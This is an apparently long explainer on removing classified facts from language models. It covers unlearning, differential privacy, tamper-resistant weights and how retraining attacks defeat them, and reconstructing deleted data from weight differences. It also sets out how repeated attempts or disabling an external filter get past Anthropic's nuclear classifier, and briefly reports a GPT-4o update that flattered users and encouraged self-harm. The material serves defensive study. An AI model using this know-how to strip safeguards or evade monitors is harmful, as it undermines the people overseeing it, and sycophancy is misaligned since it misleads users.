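Pr[unlearned model in *S*] ≤ e^*ε* · Pr[clean model in *S*] + *δ*

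and that the same holds with the two models swapped. Exact unlearning is the case where both numbers are zero. If a clean model has a 1% chance of answering "40", an *ε* of 0.1 limits the unlearned model's chance to about 1.1%, and an *ε* of 2 limits it to 7.4%. *δ* is a small extra allowance, which these figures leave out.

The simplest certified method adds enough random noise to the weights to hide any effect the forget set could have had. For the toy memory with weights of 10, 15, 15 and 5, an *ε* of 1 and a *δ* of one in 100,000 would require noise with a typical size of about 230 per weight. Noise that large would hide Larch's 40, but it would also destroy Cedar's 35.

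Better methods need less noise because they calculate how much the forget set could have affected the weights. Most of them assume that the loss is convex, or shaped like a single bowl. Training then has one lowest level to reach, and a mathematician can calculate a limit on how far removing a document would move the solution. A neural network's loss has many peaks and valleys. Some newer methods allow for this but require the loss to be smooth, and many also require a known limit on how quickly its slope changes.

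*Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) identifies the main remaining challenge as checking such assumptions for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. *SoK* (2026), a review of the field, says that convexity does not hold for modern networks.

Koloskova and colleagues' method makes no assumptions about the loss function. It limits the size of the weights or of each update, and adds noise at every step while fine-tuning the model on the retain set. Its guarantee covers the removal of particular training examples, which the researchers distinguish from removing a whole topic. The 2026 survey *Unlearning in LLMs* found no certified forgetting framework that gave practical guarantees for large language models.

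### One secret in many records

Differential privacy provides a similar guarantee before anyone asks for a deletion. It requires that adding or removing any single record makes little difference to the distribution of trained models, as measured by *ε* and *δ*, so there is little to unlearn when someone asks to delete a record. The usual method limits how much each record can contribute to a training step and adds random noise to the total.

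VaultGemma's guarantee has an *ε* of at most 2 and treats each sequence of 1,024 tokens as one record. If the Larch memo fitted into one sequence and no other document revealed the number, training on the memo could raise the chance of answering "40" from 1% to at most 7.4%. But the staff history repeats the number, and three other documents hint at it. For *k* records, the guarantee weakens from *ε* to *kε*. The table shows the effect, again leaving out *δ*, which also grows.

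| Records that reveal the number | Largest possible increase, e^(2*k*) | Limit on a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 times | 7.4% |
| 2 | 55 times | 55% |
| 3 | 403 times | none |
| 5 | about 22,000 times | none |

With three records, the formula allows the model to answer "40" every time. The real leak may be much smaller than this worst case, but the agency would have no proof. Copies make the problem worse because *VaultGemma* counts repeated sequences as separate records, and Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times. In a Google post also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) say the model will generally be able to provide a fact if many sequences contain relevant information.

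An agency could try to treat all the documents about one secret as a single record. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) calls this "secret-level" privacy and says it requires knowing the boundaries of every secret. In its example, Alice tells Bob about her divorce, and Bob's question about custody of her children reveals the divorce without mentioning it, much as the guard roster gives clues about the warheads. Finding every such document is the same task as assembling a complete forget set.

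Differential privacy therefore protects a secret that appears in one letter better than one that appears in many documents across an office. Facts that recur in hundreds of weapons reports may be among the most sensitive in an archive, yet these are the facts that differentially private training is most likely to preserve.

The protection also makes a model less capable. VaultGemma scored 11.2% on the trivia test TriviaQA, compared with 39.8% for an ordinary Google model of the same size. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that its average factual accuracy on science topics was 39.5%, compared with 50.4%. Liu considers differential privacy much more practical for fine-tuning than for pretraining, which would help an agency that starts from a public model.

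### Test questions that are themselves secret

The reversed question about Larch contains the secret number, so the question is classified too. A complete test with an answer key would be a compact list of the facts the agency most wants to protect. Only people with the right clearances could write, run or grade it, and perhaps few of them would have permission to see questions from every compartment.

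The agency also couldn't use some of the usual tools, because it couldn't send Larch questions to an outside service. Reisizadeh and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to judge answers, and *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to extract facts for its questions. The agency could still run a judging model on a classified network.

The greater loss is outside criticism. Anyone can repeat a TOFU test because its questions are public and concern invented authors. A reviewer's question exposed the faulty data in the experiment with invented birthdays, but only a small group of cleared people could notice a similar mistake in the Larch test. Publishing a failure would also be awkward, because announcing that the model had leaked the Larch number would confirm the model's answer to anyone who could query it.

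One advantage of keeping the test questions secret is that developers can't train against them. An agency could also add decoys, such as the warhead numbers of invented depots, to the training data, then remove them from the model along with the real secrets. It could then publish questions about the decoys and let outsiders test the model. But the decoys would have to closely resemble the real secrets, since the birthday experiment suggests that some invented facts are unusually easy to delete.

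### Is it a double standard to demand proof?

People who want to release unlearned models could object that nobody demands proof that a redacted document contains no secrets. Human reviewers also miss secrets, as the Department of Energy's page counts show, and agencies release documents anyway.

*Classified National Security Information* (2010), in the Code of Federal Regulations, relies on guides and procedures. A guide must "state precisely the elements of information to be protected", and agencies must review their guidance at least every five years. If someone declassifies information without authority, it stays classified, and officials must restore its markings and controls as appropriate. If the record is already open to the public at the National Archives, they must consider whether withdrawing it would draw undue attention to the secret.

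Certainty is too much to ask. Even with a formal guarantee, someone must decide how large an *ε* to accept, and an agency could reasonably tolerate a small, known error rate in models, as it does in document redaction.

But nobody knows how often reviews of models miss knowledge that remains. The Department of Energy could count the secrets that reviewers had missed because a second team could read the same pages. A second team that asks a model the same questions, or uses the same probe, will usually miss whatever the first team missed.

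A reviewer's mistake can also release more from a model than from a memo, where overlooking a line releases only that line. If a model's knowledge is only suppressed, approving it may release every fact in the forget set, because retraining on a few facts can bring back many others.

A fairer standard would be a measured error rate for facts that resemble the real secrets. Suppose an agency removed 300 such facts as decoys along with its secrets, and a separate team with full access to the weights failed to recover any of the decoys. If each decoy were an independent trial, the 95% upper confidence limit on the recovery rate would be about 1%, so about 100 of 10,000 secrets could still be recoverable. The real limit could be much higher, because the same method removed all the decoys and a single flaw in it could expose them all.

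## What can the recipient of released weights do that a reader cannot?

The recipient of a weights file can start changing it the day it is approved, so its reviewer can't be sure that people will later use the version they approved. The reviewer of the Larch memo, by contrast, approves the same page that readers will see decades later. Some of the risk is the same for weights as for paper.

### What documents and weights share

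Nobody can recall a document or a weights file once other people have copies. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it ran on its own servers, then went back to the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published. People were downloading it more than three million times a month from a single website. OpenAI could stop offering the file, but existing copies would still work.

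Later methods can also defeat a removal that looked sound at the time. A PDF that an agency redacted in 2015 became less secure in 2022, when Bland and colleagues published work on character positions. Developers who had released unlearned models before 2024 found out that year that compression could restore some of the removed knowledge. Restricted Data never becomes public automatically, so a document or model released with it removed has to withstand decades of new methods.

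### What the recipient can do with the file

Suppose a hosted service allows each user 200 questions a day. A user would need nearly 14 years to ask a million questions, and the operator could keep a record of every one. Someone with the weights and enough hardware to generate ten answers a second could ask as many in about 28 hours without anyone else knowing.

The recipient may not need to ask many questions, because the software that runs the model calculates a probability for every possible next token. If the model gives "40" a probability of 3% and every other likely number 1%, a user of the service might need hundreds of answers to notice the difference, while the recipient can see it after one calculation.

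The recipient can also alter the model, and relearning experiments show that further training can restore removed knowledge. People routinely alter released models. According to Casper and colleagues, users have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Recipients can also delete some of the weights, compress the file or merge the model with another.

The recipient can also connect the model to other data. Casper and colleagues describe a model whose weights contained no knowledge of biological threats but which could still answer questions about them when someone gave it a relevant textbook or scientific paper. Unlearning can't prevent this, since the missing knowledge comes from outside the weights.

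Readers of a redacted memo can enlarge it, adjust its contrast and compare it with other documents, but none of this changes what is on the page.

### A limit that nobody can measure

A reader can't extract more information from a fixed page than it contains. If a reader knows only that the number redacted from a memo has two digits, and all 90 two-digit numbers are equally likely, the reader is missing log₂(90), or about 6.5, bits of information. If nothing else on the page depends on the number, no amount of study will recover those bits.

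The same rule applies to a fixed file of weights. Let *S* be the secret, *W* the weights, and *Y* anything a recipient can compute from the weights, including a retrained model. If *I*(*S*; *W*) is the number of bits that the weights reveal about the secret, a basic theorem of information theory states that

*I*(*S*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*S*; *W*)

Processing can make information easier to use but can't create it. This is true of retraining as long as the new training data contain no information about the secret. That is why Deeb and Roger kept the facts they tested out of the retraining data.

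Two of the earlier edits to the four-weight toy memory each made it answer 0 for Larch and 35 for Cedar. One left the weights at −30, 15, 15 and 5, and the other left them at −14, 7, 7 and 21. A user who could only ask questions could not tell the two edited memories apart.

A recipient who knows that the memory was trained from zero can also try to calculate the original first weight, because such training always makes it equal to the second minus the fourth. In the file with −30, that gives 15 − 5 = 10, and 10 + 15 + 15 is 40, so the file still contains the whole secret. In the other file, 7 − 21 gives −14, which is already the first weight, so the result is still 0. The same edit would have produced the same four weights if Larch had held 41 warheads, so the recipient cannot learn anything about the number from this file.

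Nobody knows how to do the equivalent calculation for a language model. An agency would have to know what the final weights would have been for every possible Larch number. It could train and unlearn 90 versions of the model, each many times to allow for the randomness of training, but it would still have to compare patterns across billions of weights. As with probes, a successful recovery shows only the minimum amount of information left in the weights, and a better method may later recover more.

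### Comparing two versions

The limit for one file doesn't apply to someone who has both the original and the unlearned weights. *Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (2024) explains that, apart from the randomness of training, the two models differ only because of the removed data, so their differences carry information about that data.

In the toy memory, subtracting the clean file (−14, 7, 7, 21) from the original (10, 15, 15, 5) gives differences of 24, 8, 8 and −16. The three that affect Larch (24, 8 and 8) add up to 40, and the three that affect Cedar (8, 8 and −16) add up to 0. Anyone with the original could already have queried it about Larch, but in a model that stores millions of facts, the comparison shows which one somebody thought worth removing.

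A recipient who has a model's weights from before and after unlearning may be able to reconstruct the deleted data, even if the unlearning was done well. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes experiments on simple models in which researchers deleted one training example, retrained the model fully without it, and then tried to reconstruct the example from the two versions. The attack worked even though full retraining is the strongest form of removal available.

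*Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) reports something similar for a small language model, Phi-1.5, trained on TOFU's invented authors. On a measure of how often the researchers could extract removed answers, the retrained model scored 0.005, the original 0.070, and the two used together 0.120. With approximate methods such as gradient ascent and NPO, the combined score was only 0.073 to 0.090, so retraining, the cleanest removal, revealed the most to someone who had both versions. The likely reason is that approximate unlearning damages other parts of the model, and this damage obscures the differences that reveal the removed answers.

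Comparing a model's weights from before and after unlearning can also reveal information about data that nobody asked to remove. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which access to both versions made it easier to tell whether a retained document had been in the training data.

When Chuck Hansen combined differently redacted copies of documents, each word he recovered was printed on at least one copy. Someone with two models, however, can calculate a number that neither model reveals alone. Suppose an agency adds large random noise to the toy memory's weights and releases the result, then later releases the cleansed weights with the same noise added. Each file looks meaningless alone, but subtracting one from the other cancels the noise and leaves the difference between the original and cleansed weights, which is 24, 8, 8 and −16.

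An agency that releases successive versions therefore has to review them as a set. It needs fresh noise for every release, and it has to assume that contractors with different versions may compare them. Emergency fixes are especially awkward because if the agency discovers the Larch number in a released model and quickly publishes a corrected one, anyone who kept the old file can compare the two to find the mistake.

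Even a first release may have a public predecessor, because an agency that fine-tunes a public model starts from a file that anyone can download. Recipients can compare the release with that model, though not with the version from just before unlearning unless it leaks. If "40" is three times as likely in the agency's version as in the public model, the agency's records are the obvious explanation.

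### Training weights to resist retraining

Some researchers have tried to make released weights hard to alter in harmful ways. The best-known attempt is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested on a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights. TAR rehearses the attack during training:

1. Apply an unlearning method to the model.
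2. Make a copy and retrain it for 64 steps, as an attacker might.
3. Measure how far the attack succeeded, and adjust the original model so that the same attack would do worse.
4. Adjust the original to preserve its other abilities as well, then go back to the second step.

The model went through 750 rounds of this. The combined loss was

*L* = *λ*₁ · average *L*(attacked copy) + *λ*₂ · *L*(retain)

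where the average covers several kinds of attack. The definition of success for the defender turned out to matter. When the loss rewarded large errors in the attacked copy, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, and the copy soon recovered. A loss that rewarded uncertainty, with the probability spread widely over possible next tokens, held up through the whole rehearsal.

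In the original tests, the model scored 70.5% on WMDP's biology questions before treatment and 28.1% after it. Across 26 retraining attacks, its average score rose only to 35.2%, compared with 64.9% for a model treated with RMU. The treatment also lowered general knowledge scores by 10.6 percentage points, averaged over three versions of the experiment.

TAR's developers claimed that one version could resist up to 5,000 steps of retraining. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) soon weakened that claim in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They ran three of the original attacks on this version five times each, changing only the random seed. The original paper had reported two of these attacks as complete failures and the third as a partial success, at about 45%. In the new runs, the best result for every attack was above 60%.

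A single failed attack is poor evidence of security. An attack that works one time in five has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries. Tamirisa and colleagues now claim resistance to "hundreds of steps" of fine-tuning.

Qi and colleagues also found more damage than the original tests had shown. The treated model's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense.

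Later tests have mostly confirmed that such protection is weak. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models, including five with added defenses. For every model, at least one attack made it much more willing to answer harmful requests while largely preserving its abilities. The study tested whether models refuse requests, not whether they have lost knowledge.

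In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), Rosati, Zeng and colleagues tested removed knowledge directly by counting how many steps of retraining a model needed to score 60% on WMDP's biology questions. They repeated this with different step sizes (*η* in the training rule). The table gives some of their results, including those for a model from *Deep Ignorance* (2025) whose developers filtered hazardous biology out of the data before training.

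| Model | Score before retraining | Steps needed, smallest *η* | Steps needed, *η* 10 times larger | Steps needed, *η* 30 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, nothing removed | 48.2% | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| RMU | 25.9% | more than 510 | 30 | 23 |
| TAR | 29.0% | more than 510 | 66 | 66 |
| *Deep Ignorance*, filtered data | 40.8% | – | more than 510 | 126 |

The recipient chooses the step size, so the lowest number in each row matters most. By that measure, TAR took about three times as many steps as RMU, and filtering did better than either. A defender who tested only the smallest step size would instead conclude that RMU and TAR both worked.

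The amount of text in a training step varies. In two of the attacks that Qi and colleagues repeated, a step covered 32 passages in one and 64 in the other, so the 126 steps here are hard to compare with the 10,000 steps of retraining in *Deep Ignorance*'s own tests. Casper and colleagues put the best resistance found by independent testers at several hundred steps, although developers often report thousands. Xiao and colleagues reported encouraging results in 2026, but these came from their own tests, and TAR's history is a reason to wait for independent ones.

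Money may be a better measure. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that those 10,000 steps cost about $200. If the cost per step grew in proportion to the number of weights and the number of steps stayed the same, a model 100 times larger would take about $20,000. According to the essay, nobody has rigorously studied how resistance changes with size, but a foreign intelligence service could easily afford $20,000 for a weapons secret.

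Rosati and colleagues also built their own defense, SpecDef, which makes retraining unstable without changing the model's answers. A tiny model that multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3 turns an input of 1 into 6. If its weights are changed to 2,000 and 0.003, the answer is still 6, but adding 0.01 to the second weight now raises it by 20 instead of 0.02. Ordinary training steps become far too large, and the model breaks down. The researchers scaled up parts of five layers by a factor of 10,000 in an unlearned model with eight billion weights. When they tried to restore its score on WMDP's biology questions with a standard training method, the model broke down within about 20 steps every time. The defense was less consistent when they trained a model of the same size to answer harmful requests, and some attempts succeeded. Scaling by itself hardly changed scores on general tests.

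The researchers acknowledge that someone who understands the defense can undo it by multiplying 2,000 by 0.003 to get an ordinary 6 back. The researchers also prove that, under standard assumptions, a recipient can undo any defense of this broad type with an amount of computation that grows only in proportion to the size of the model. SpecDef may stop people from removing safeguards by accident, but it would not stop a determined expert.

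Qi and colleagues compare such defenses to a safe, which can earn a rating for withstanding an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. That rating is useful if a guard will arrive within 15 minutes, but nobody will interrupt a foreign laboratory that has a copy of the weights.

### Hosted access as a reading room

An agency that can't make the weights safe to release can keep them and let people use the model through a service. This resembles a supervised reading room, where researchers can consult a file but can't take it home. Staff know who is there, can limit how much each visitor sees, and can withdraw the file if they find a mistake.

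The operator of a hosted model has similar controls. It can check users' identities, log their questions, limit how many they ask and withdraw the model. If a reviewer discovers that the model has been revealing the Larch number, the agency can search the logs for everyone who received it. If the agency had released the weights, it would have no such logs and would not know whom to ask.

These controls have gaps. A user who has learned "40" still knows it after the operator withdraws the model. Someone can spread questions over many accounts, or use the answers to train another model. Some commercial services let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the operator's servers, which gives them some of the power to alter it that a recipient of the weights would have. An agency worried about suppressed knowledge would have to switch that feature off.

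The operator also has to keep the weights file from being stolen, since a thief would have everything a legitimate recipient has. That job is at least fairly well defined. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that an organization can keep weights on central, secured servers, whereas the know-how behind a model is spread across documents, conversations and people's memories.

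Casper and colleagues discuss a few arrangements between hosting a model and releasing its weights. An operator could give users most of a model's layers and keep the rest, but in small models attackers have easily reconstructed small missing portions. The operator could also tie the model to secure hardware, or release encrypted weights that work only with inputs the operator has also encrypted. Existing encryption systems can handle models with tens of millions of weights, about a thousandth the size of a 70-billion-weight model.

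### A filter for nuclear conversations

Hosted services can also screen conversations with a classifier, a separate model that sorts text into categories. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that on August 21, 2025, the AI company Anthropic announced a classifier, developed with NNSA, to spot conversations about building nuclear weapons. NNSA staff had spent a year testing Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment, and then gave the company a list of warning signs written at a classification level that allowed its employees to see it.

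Anthropic tested the classifier on artificial conversations to avoid showing users' real ones to the government. The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning conversations and flagged none of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was 96.2%.

These figures are consistent only if about 73% of the test conversations were concerning. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the total as more than 300, which suggests that roughly 80 were harmless. With no false alarms among those 80, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 4%.

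Real traffic is very different from the test. Suppose ten conversations in a million are concerning, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would catch nine or ten of the concerning conversations, but also flag about 10,000 harmless ones. Anthropic found false alarms when it tried the classifier on some of Claude's real traffic, including conversations about news from the Middle East. A further step that summarized several flagged conversations together identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught test questions from Anthropic employees who didn't know it was running.

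The classifier misses 5.2% of concerning conversations, so someone who made 20 independent attempts would have about a 66% chance of getting at least one past it. They would also set off about 19 alarms on average, and the operator could close the account long before the twentieth attempt.

A recipient can run released weights without being flagged, because the classifier that checks conversations is a separate program and the model works without it. An agency could include a copy of the classifier in the download, but Casper and colleagues call such external filters "trivial" for recipients to disable.

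A filter for particular secrets would create another problem, because the filter itself would be classified. To block the right number for Larch but allow wrong ones, it would have to distinguish 40 from 41, and anyone who had a copy could try every number and see which one it blocked. Anthropic's classifier looks for a kind of conversation, so NNSA could help build it without revealing the facts it wanted to protect.

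## Does keeping the secret apart from the start solve the problem?

Conversation filters and unlearning methods both deal with knowledge that is already in the model. An agency that hasn't started training can separate the secret earlier, while it is still in text that a reviewer can read. The agency has four main options: remove the secret text from the training data, confine what the model learns from that text to weights the agency can delete later, train separate models on separate sets of records, or keep the secrets in a document library that the model can consult.

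### Filtering the text before training

If an agency removes all five Larch documents before training, no weight changes in response to them. For those documents, the result is as good as exact unlearning, and nobody has to find where the weights store their contents.

*Deep Ignorance* describes a test of data filtering on models with 6.9 billion weights. The researchers trained some on ordinary text and others on text without hazardous biology. Their filter had two stages:

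1. Software compared every document with a list of terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, went straight into the training data.
2. A classifier read the rest and rejected those it judged hazardous.

The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training did. The strictest version of the filter didn't use the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, about 8% of the main training set. Neither version noticeably lowered scores on tests of general knowledge.

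The filtered models did little better than chance when the researchers separately measured the probability the models assigned to each answer. The models did better on multiple-choice questions, but these are a poor measure of knowledge, because always picking the longest answer on WMDP's biology test earns a score of 46%.

The filtered models' main advantage was their resistance to retraining. They withstood 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology text, although one of them did much worse in Rosati and colleagues' later tests. This test partly measures how fast a model can learn a subject from new text. A second test, in which the researchers retrained the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, is better evidence of what was already in the weights. Models treated with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles hidden states on hazardous topics, quickly regained their knowledge,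 but the filtered models did not, presumably because they had never learned it.

How slowly a model relearns hardly matters for a secret like the Larch number, because a recipient can't teach the model the number without already having it. Someone restoring a whole field of knowledge needs text to train on, and that text may cost more than the computing. *Deep Ignorance* notes that WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

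The filtered models could still use hazardous text in a prompt. On 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, they answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood both retraining and a prompt that included the relevant text.

The researchers also tried adding false biology to the training data, somewhat like typing a wrong number over the "40". This didn't improve on filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect that even false text made the models more familiar with the subject, which helped them guess.

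### Blacking out words in the training data

Removing whole documents discards a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) puts the precision of the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* at 44% when it caught 98% of hazardous documents. At that rate, a filter that caught 980 of 1,000 hazardous documents would also discard about 1,250 harmless ones. The 20 it missed might not matter much when the aim is to remove knowledge of a whole field, but one missed memo could teach a model the Larch number.

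In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead, which is much closer to redaction. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. One version of their method replaces each medical token with a marker meaning "hidden". The other leaves the token in the text but doesn't train the model to predict it.

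Only replacing the secret resembles covering it with black ink. Suppose the memo says that Larch held 40 warheads, two in each of 20 bunkers. If "40" stays in the input while the model learns to predict "20", the secret number affects the model's weights. Replacing the number prevents this, but using one marker per token still shows how many tokens are missing, just as typing one X per letter shows the length of a word.

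For the largest model, replacing medical tokens reduced performance on medical text as much as cutting training by a factor of more than 7,000. Filtering out whole documents had the same effect as cutting it by a factor of about 30. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and did slightly worse in biology, but its scores in other subjects held up. Restoring its medical ability took 13 times as much retraining text as it did for a model treated with RMU.

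The better result makes sense because secrets and harmless text often share a document. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases quoted in English documents, even though its developers had tried to train it on English alone. Similarly, a ten-page budget letter about office furniture might contain one sentence about Larch.

Token filtering still depends on a classifier, and the one the researchers used disagreed with the reference labels about 11% of the time. When they deliberately added more errors, the filter became much less effective. Removing more text partly compensated for a poor classifier, but the models lost some general ability.

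### A number compared with a skill

The Chinese company Moonshot used data filtering on a far larger model, with less impressive results. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training because it planned to publish the weights. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report, the company filtered both the training text and the tasks for reinforcement learning, where the model practices tasks and training reinforces what worked.

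On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks. The released model solved 81%, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

Moonshot wanted to avoid publishing weights that would raise the limit of what open models could do in cyberattacks, which is a narrower aim than removing the skill. By Moonshot's count, an open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%, so only the version without cuts would have raised that limit.

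The effect may have been small partly because the filter was applied late. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as having the same base as K3 and differing mainly in its later training. Filtering the later training couldn't remove anything K3 had already learned. An agency that fine-tuned a model on unfiltered records and then filtered only the next batch would have the same problem.

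Another likely reason is that hacking is a skill that a model can learn from material that never mentions hacking. Finding a security flaw is much like finding any other bug, and a model that practices writing and repairing software gets better at both. But a model can learn how many warheads Larch held only from documents that state the number or give clues to it.

The evidence for this distinction between facts and skills is incomplete. *Deep Ignorance* distinguishes precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, from tendencies such as writing toxic text, which filtering has not reliably prevented, but it doesn't compare facts with skills. Medicine involves many skills, yet Rathi and Radford filtered it out fairly well, perhaps because it has a distinctive vocabulary and their models were small. They acknowledge that their classifier detects medical knowledge, and that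 text without any could still improve a model's medical ability.

A model trained on a weapons archive would learn both specific facts, such as depot numbers, and engineering judgment. Filtering the training data could plausibly keep out the depot numbers, but it might have much less effect on engineering judgment, which the model could also develop from unclassified textbooks.

### Reserving weights for the secret

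An agency may want a model that knows the secrets for its own staff and a version without them for release. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to get both from one training run. Developers choose in advance which weights each kind of text can change, then delete the weights reserved for the unwanted kind.

The ordinary training rule needs only one addition, a switch *m* that is 1 if the current text may change the weight and 0 if it may not:

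*w* ← *w* − *m* · *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

The four-weight toy memory shows why keeping the secret apart from the start helps. Its first three weights add up to Larch's number and its last three to Cedar's. Suppose Larch text can change only the first weight, and Cedar text changes the other three. Training from zero then gives weights of about 16.7, 11.7, 11.7 and 11.7, which still produce 40 for Larch and 35 for Cedar.

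Setting the first weight to zero leaves Cedar's answer at 35 and changes Larch's to about 23.3, a wrong answer that comes entirely from Cedar's number. If Larch had held 41 warheads, only the deleted weight would have differed, so the remaining three contain no information about the secret. After ordinary training, deleting the same weight left the other two at 15 each, and those values depended on Larch.

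Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version for language models, called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), and published their experiments in December 2025. It works as follows:

1. Reserve a small part of every layer for the restricted subject. In their larger model, this was 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each MLP and one of the 32 attention heads, the parallel units that carry out the attention step.
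2. Sort the training text into restricted, ordinary and unsorted.
3. For restricted text, let the model use all its weights to predict the next token, but update only the reserved ones.
4. For ordinary text, temporarily set the reserved weights to zero, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
5. For unsorted text, train all the weights normally.
6. After training, set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

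In the first experiment, the researchers aimed to remove knowledge of Spanish from a model with 64 million weights, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. To imitate labeling mistakes, they put some of the Spanish stories in the unsorted group.

When the researchers mislabeled 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, the finished model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. By that measure, less than 1% of what it could have learned from the mislabeled stories ended up outside the reserved weights. A data filter that missed the same stories would have let the model learn from all of them. The leak also shrank as the model grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

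Cloud and colleagues call the likely mechanism absorption. The reserved weights first learn to predict Spanish from correctly labeled text. When an unlabeled Spanish story later appears in training, those weights already predict much of it, leaving less error for the other weights to correct. In support of this, Shilov and colleagues found that unlabeled Spanish changed the reserved weights much more than unlabeled English did.

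In the second experiment, they trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. They compared SGTM against two filters, a weak one that dropped biology articles and a strict one that also dropped medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science. The table gives the loss of ability in each area as the percentage of training an ordinary model could skip and still do as well as the model being tested. The last column gives the number of retraining steps needed to bring biology back to an ordinary model's level.

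| Method | Biology | Related sciences | Other subjects | Steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 350 |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5–6% | 350 |
| RMU | – | – | – | 50 |

The negative numbers mean that the filtered models did better than an ordinary model on other subjects, because the training time saved by filtering went to those subjects. SGTM did slightly worse than the ordinary model there, but it kept more knowledge of the related sciences than the strict filter. It resisted retraining as well as the strict filter did, though a further check suggested that this was partly because the SGTM model was slightly weaker overall.

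These averages are weak evidence about individual secrets. Leaking less than 1% of a language is a good result, but training on a mislabeled memo could still store one secret number in the shared weights. Even perfect labels would not provide the toy memory's guarantee, because unsorted text passes through the reserved weights while it trains the others. What the reserved weights have learned can therefore influence the rest of the model.

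### One module for each compartment

A newer method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), gives each restricted subject its own removable block of weights. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues tested it with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialized programming language in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). Some of the nuclear physics papers they used came from the Department of Energy's public research repository.

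If a model has four modules that can each be switched on or off, one training run produces 16 versions of it. This could partly answer Mehta's objection that one model for the whole Pentagon would give people information they aren't cleared to see. The operator could switch on only the modules a user is cleared for, and delete the restricted ones before giving the model file to a contractor.

In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, GRAM came close to matching separately trained, filtered models, and needed a fifth of the computing to produce five versions. With half the labels missing, a GRAM model with its restricted modules switched off predicted restricted text as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training. A model trained on filtered data did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through. Even the 60% partly reflects general language ability,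 since a model can predict much of a physics paper just by knowing English.

In GRAM's main experiment, text on a restricted subject updated the shared weights about half the time, as well as its own module. This makes the full model more capable, but the shared weights have still learned from restricted text after someone deletes the module. An agency could reduce the shared updates from restricted text to zero, which would make the full model somewhat less capable. The researchers also don't know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would preserve the separation.

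A simpler design separates the restricted knowledge more completely. The developer trains a base model on harmless text, freezes its weights, then trains a small add-on, called an adapter, for each restricted subject. The base model never learns from the restricted text, so removing the adapter removes that text's influence. In Roland and colleagues' tests, adapters did about as well as GRAM when used one at a time, but less well when several were active at once.

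If an agency starts with a public model, removing every adapter leaves that same public model. A release is useful only if the agency has also trained the model on records it is willing to share, which requires sorting the archive first.

### Training separate models on separate records

SISA, the form of exact unlearning that trains a separate model on each part of the data, takes this separation further. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) also divided each part into slices, added the slices to training one at a time, and saved a copy of the weights before each addition. To delete a document, the developer goes back to the last copy saved before the model saw it and continues training without that document.

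SISA handled eight deletions from a set of shopping records 4.63 times faster than full retraining when the data was split into 20 parts of 50 slices each. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, SISA handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times faster than full retraining, and accuracy fell by more than 19 points because each model was trained on too few pictures. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced that loss to about two points.

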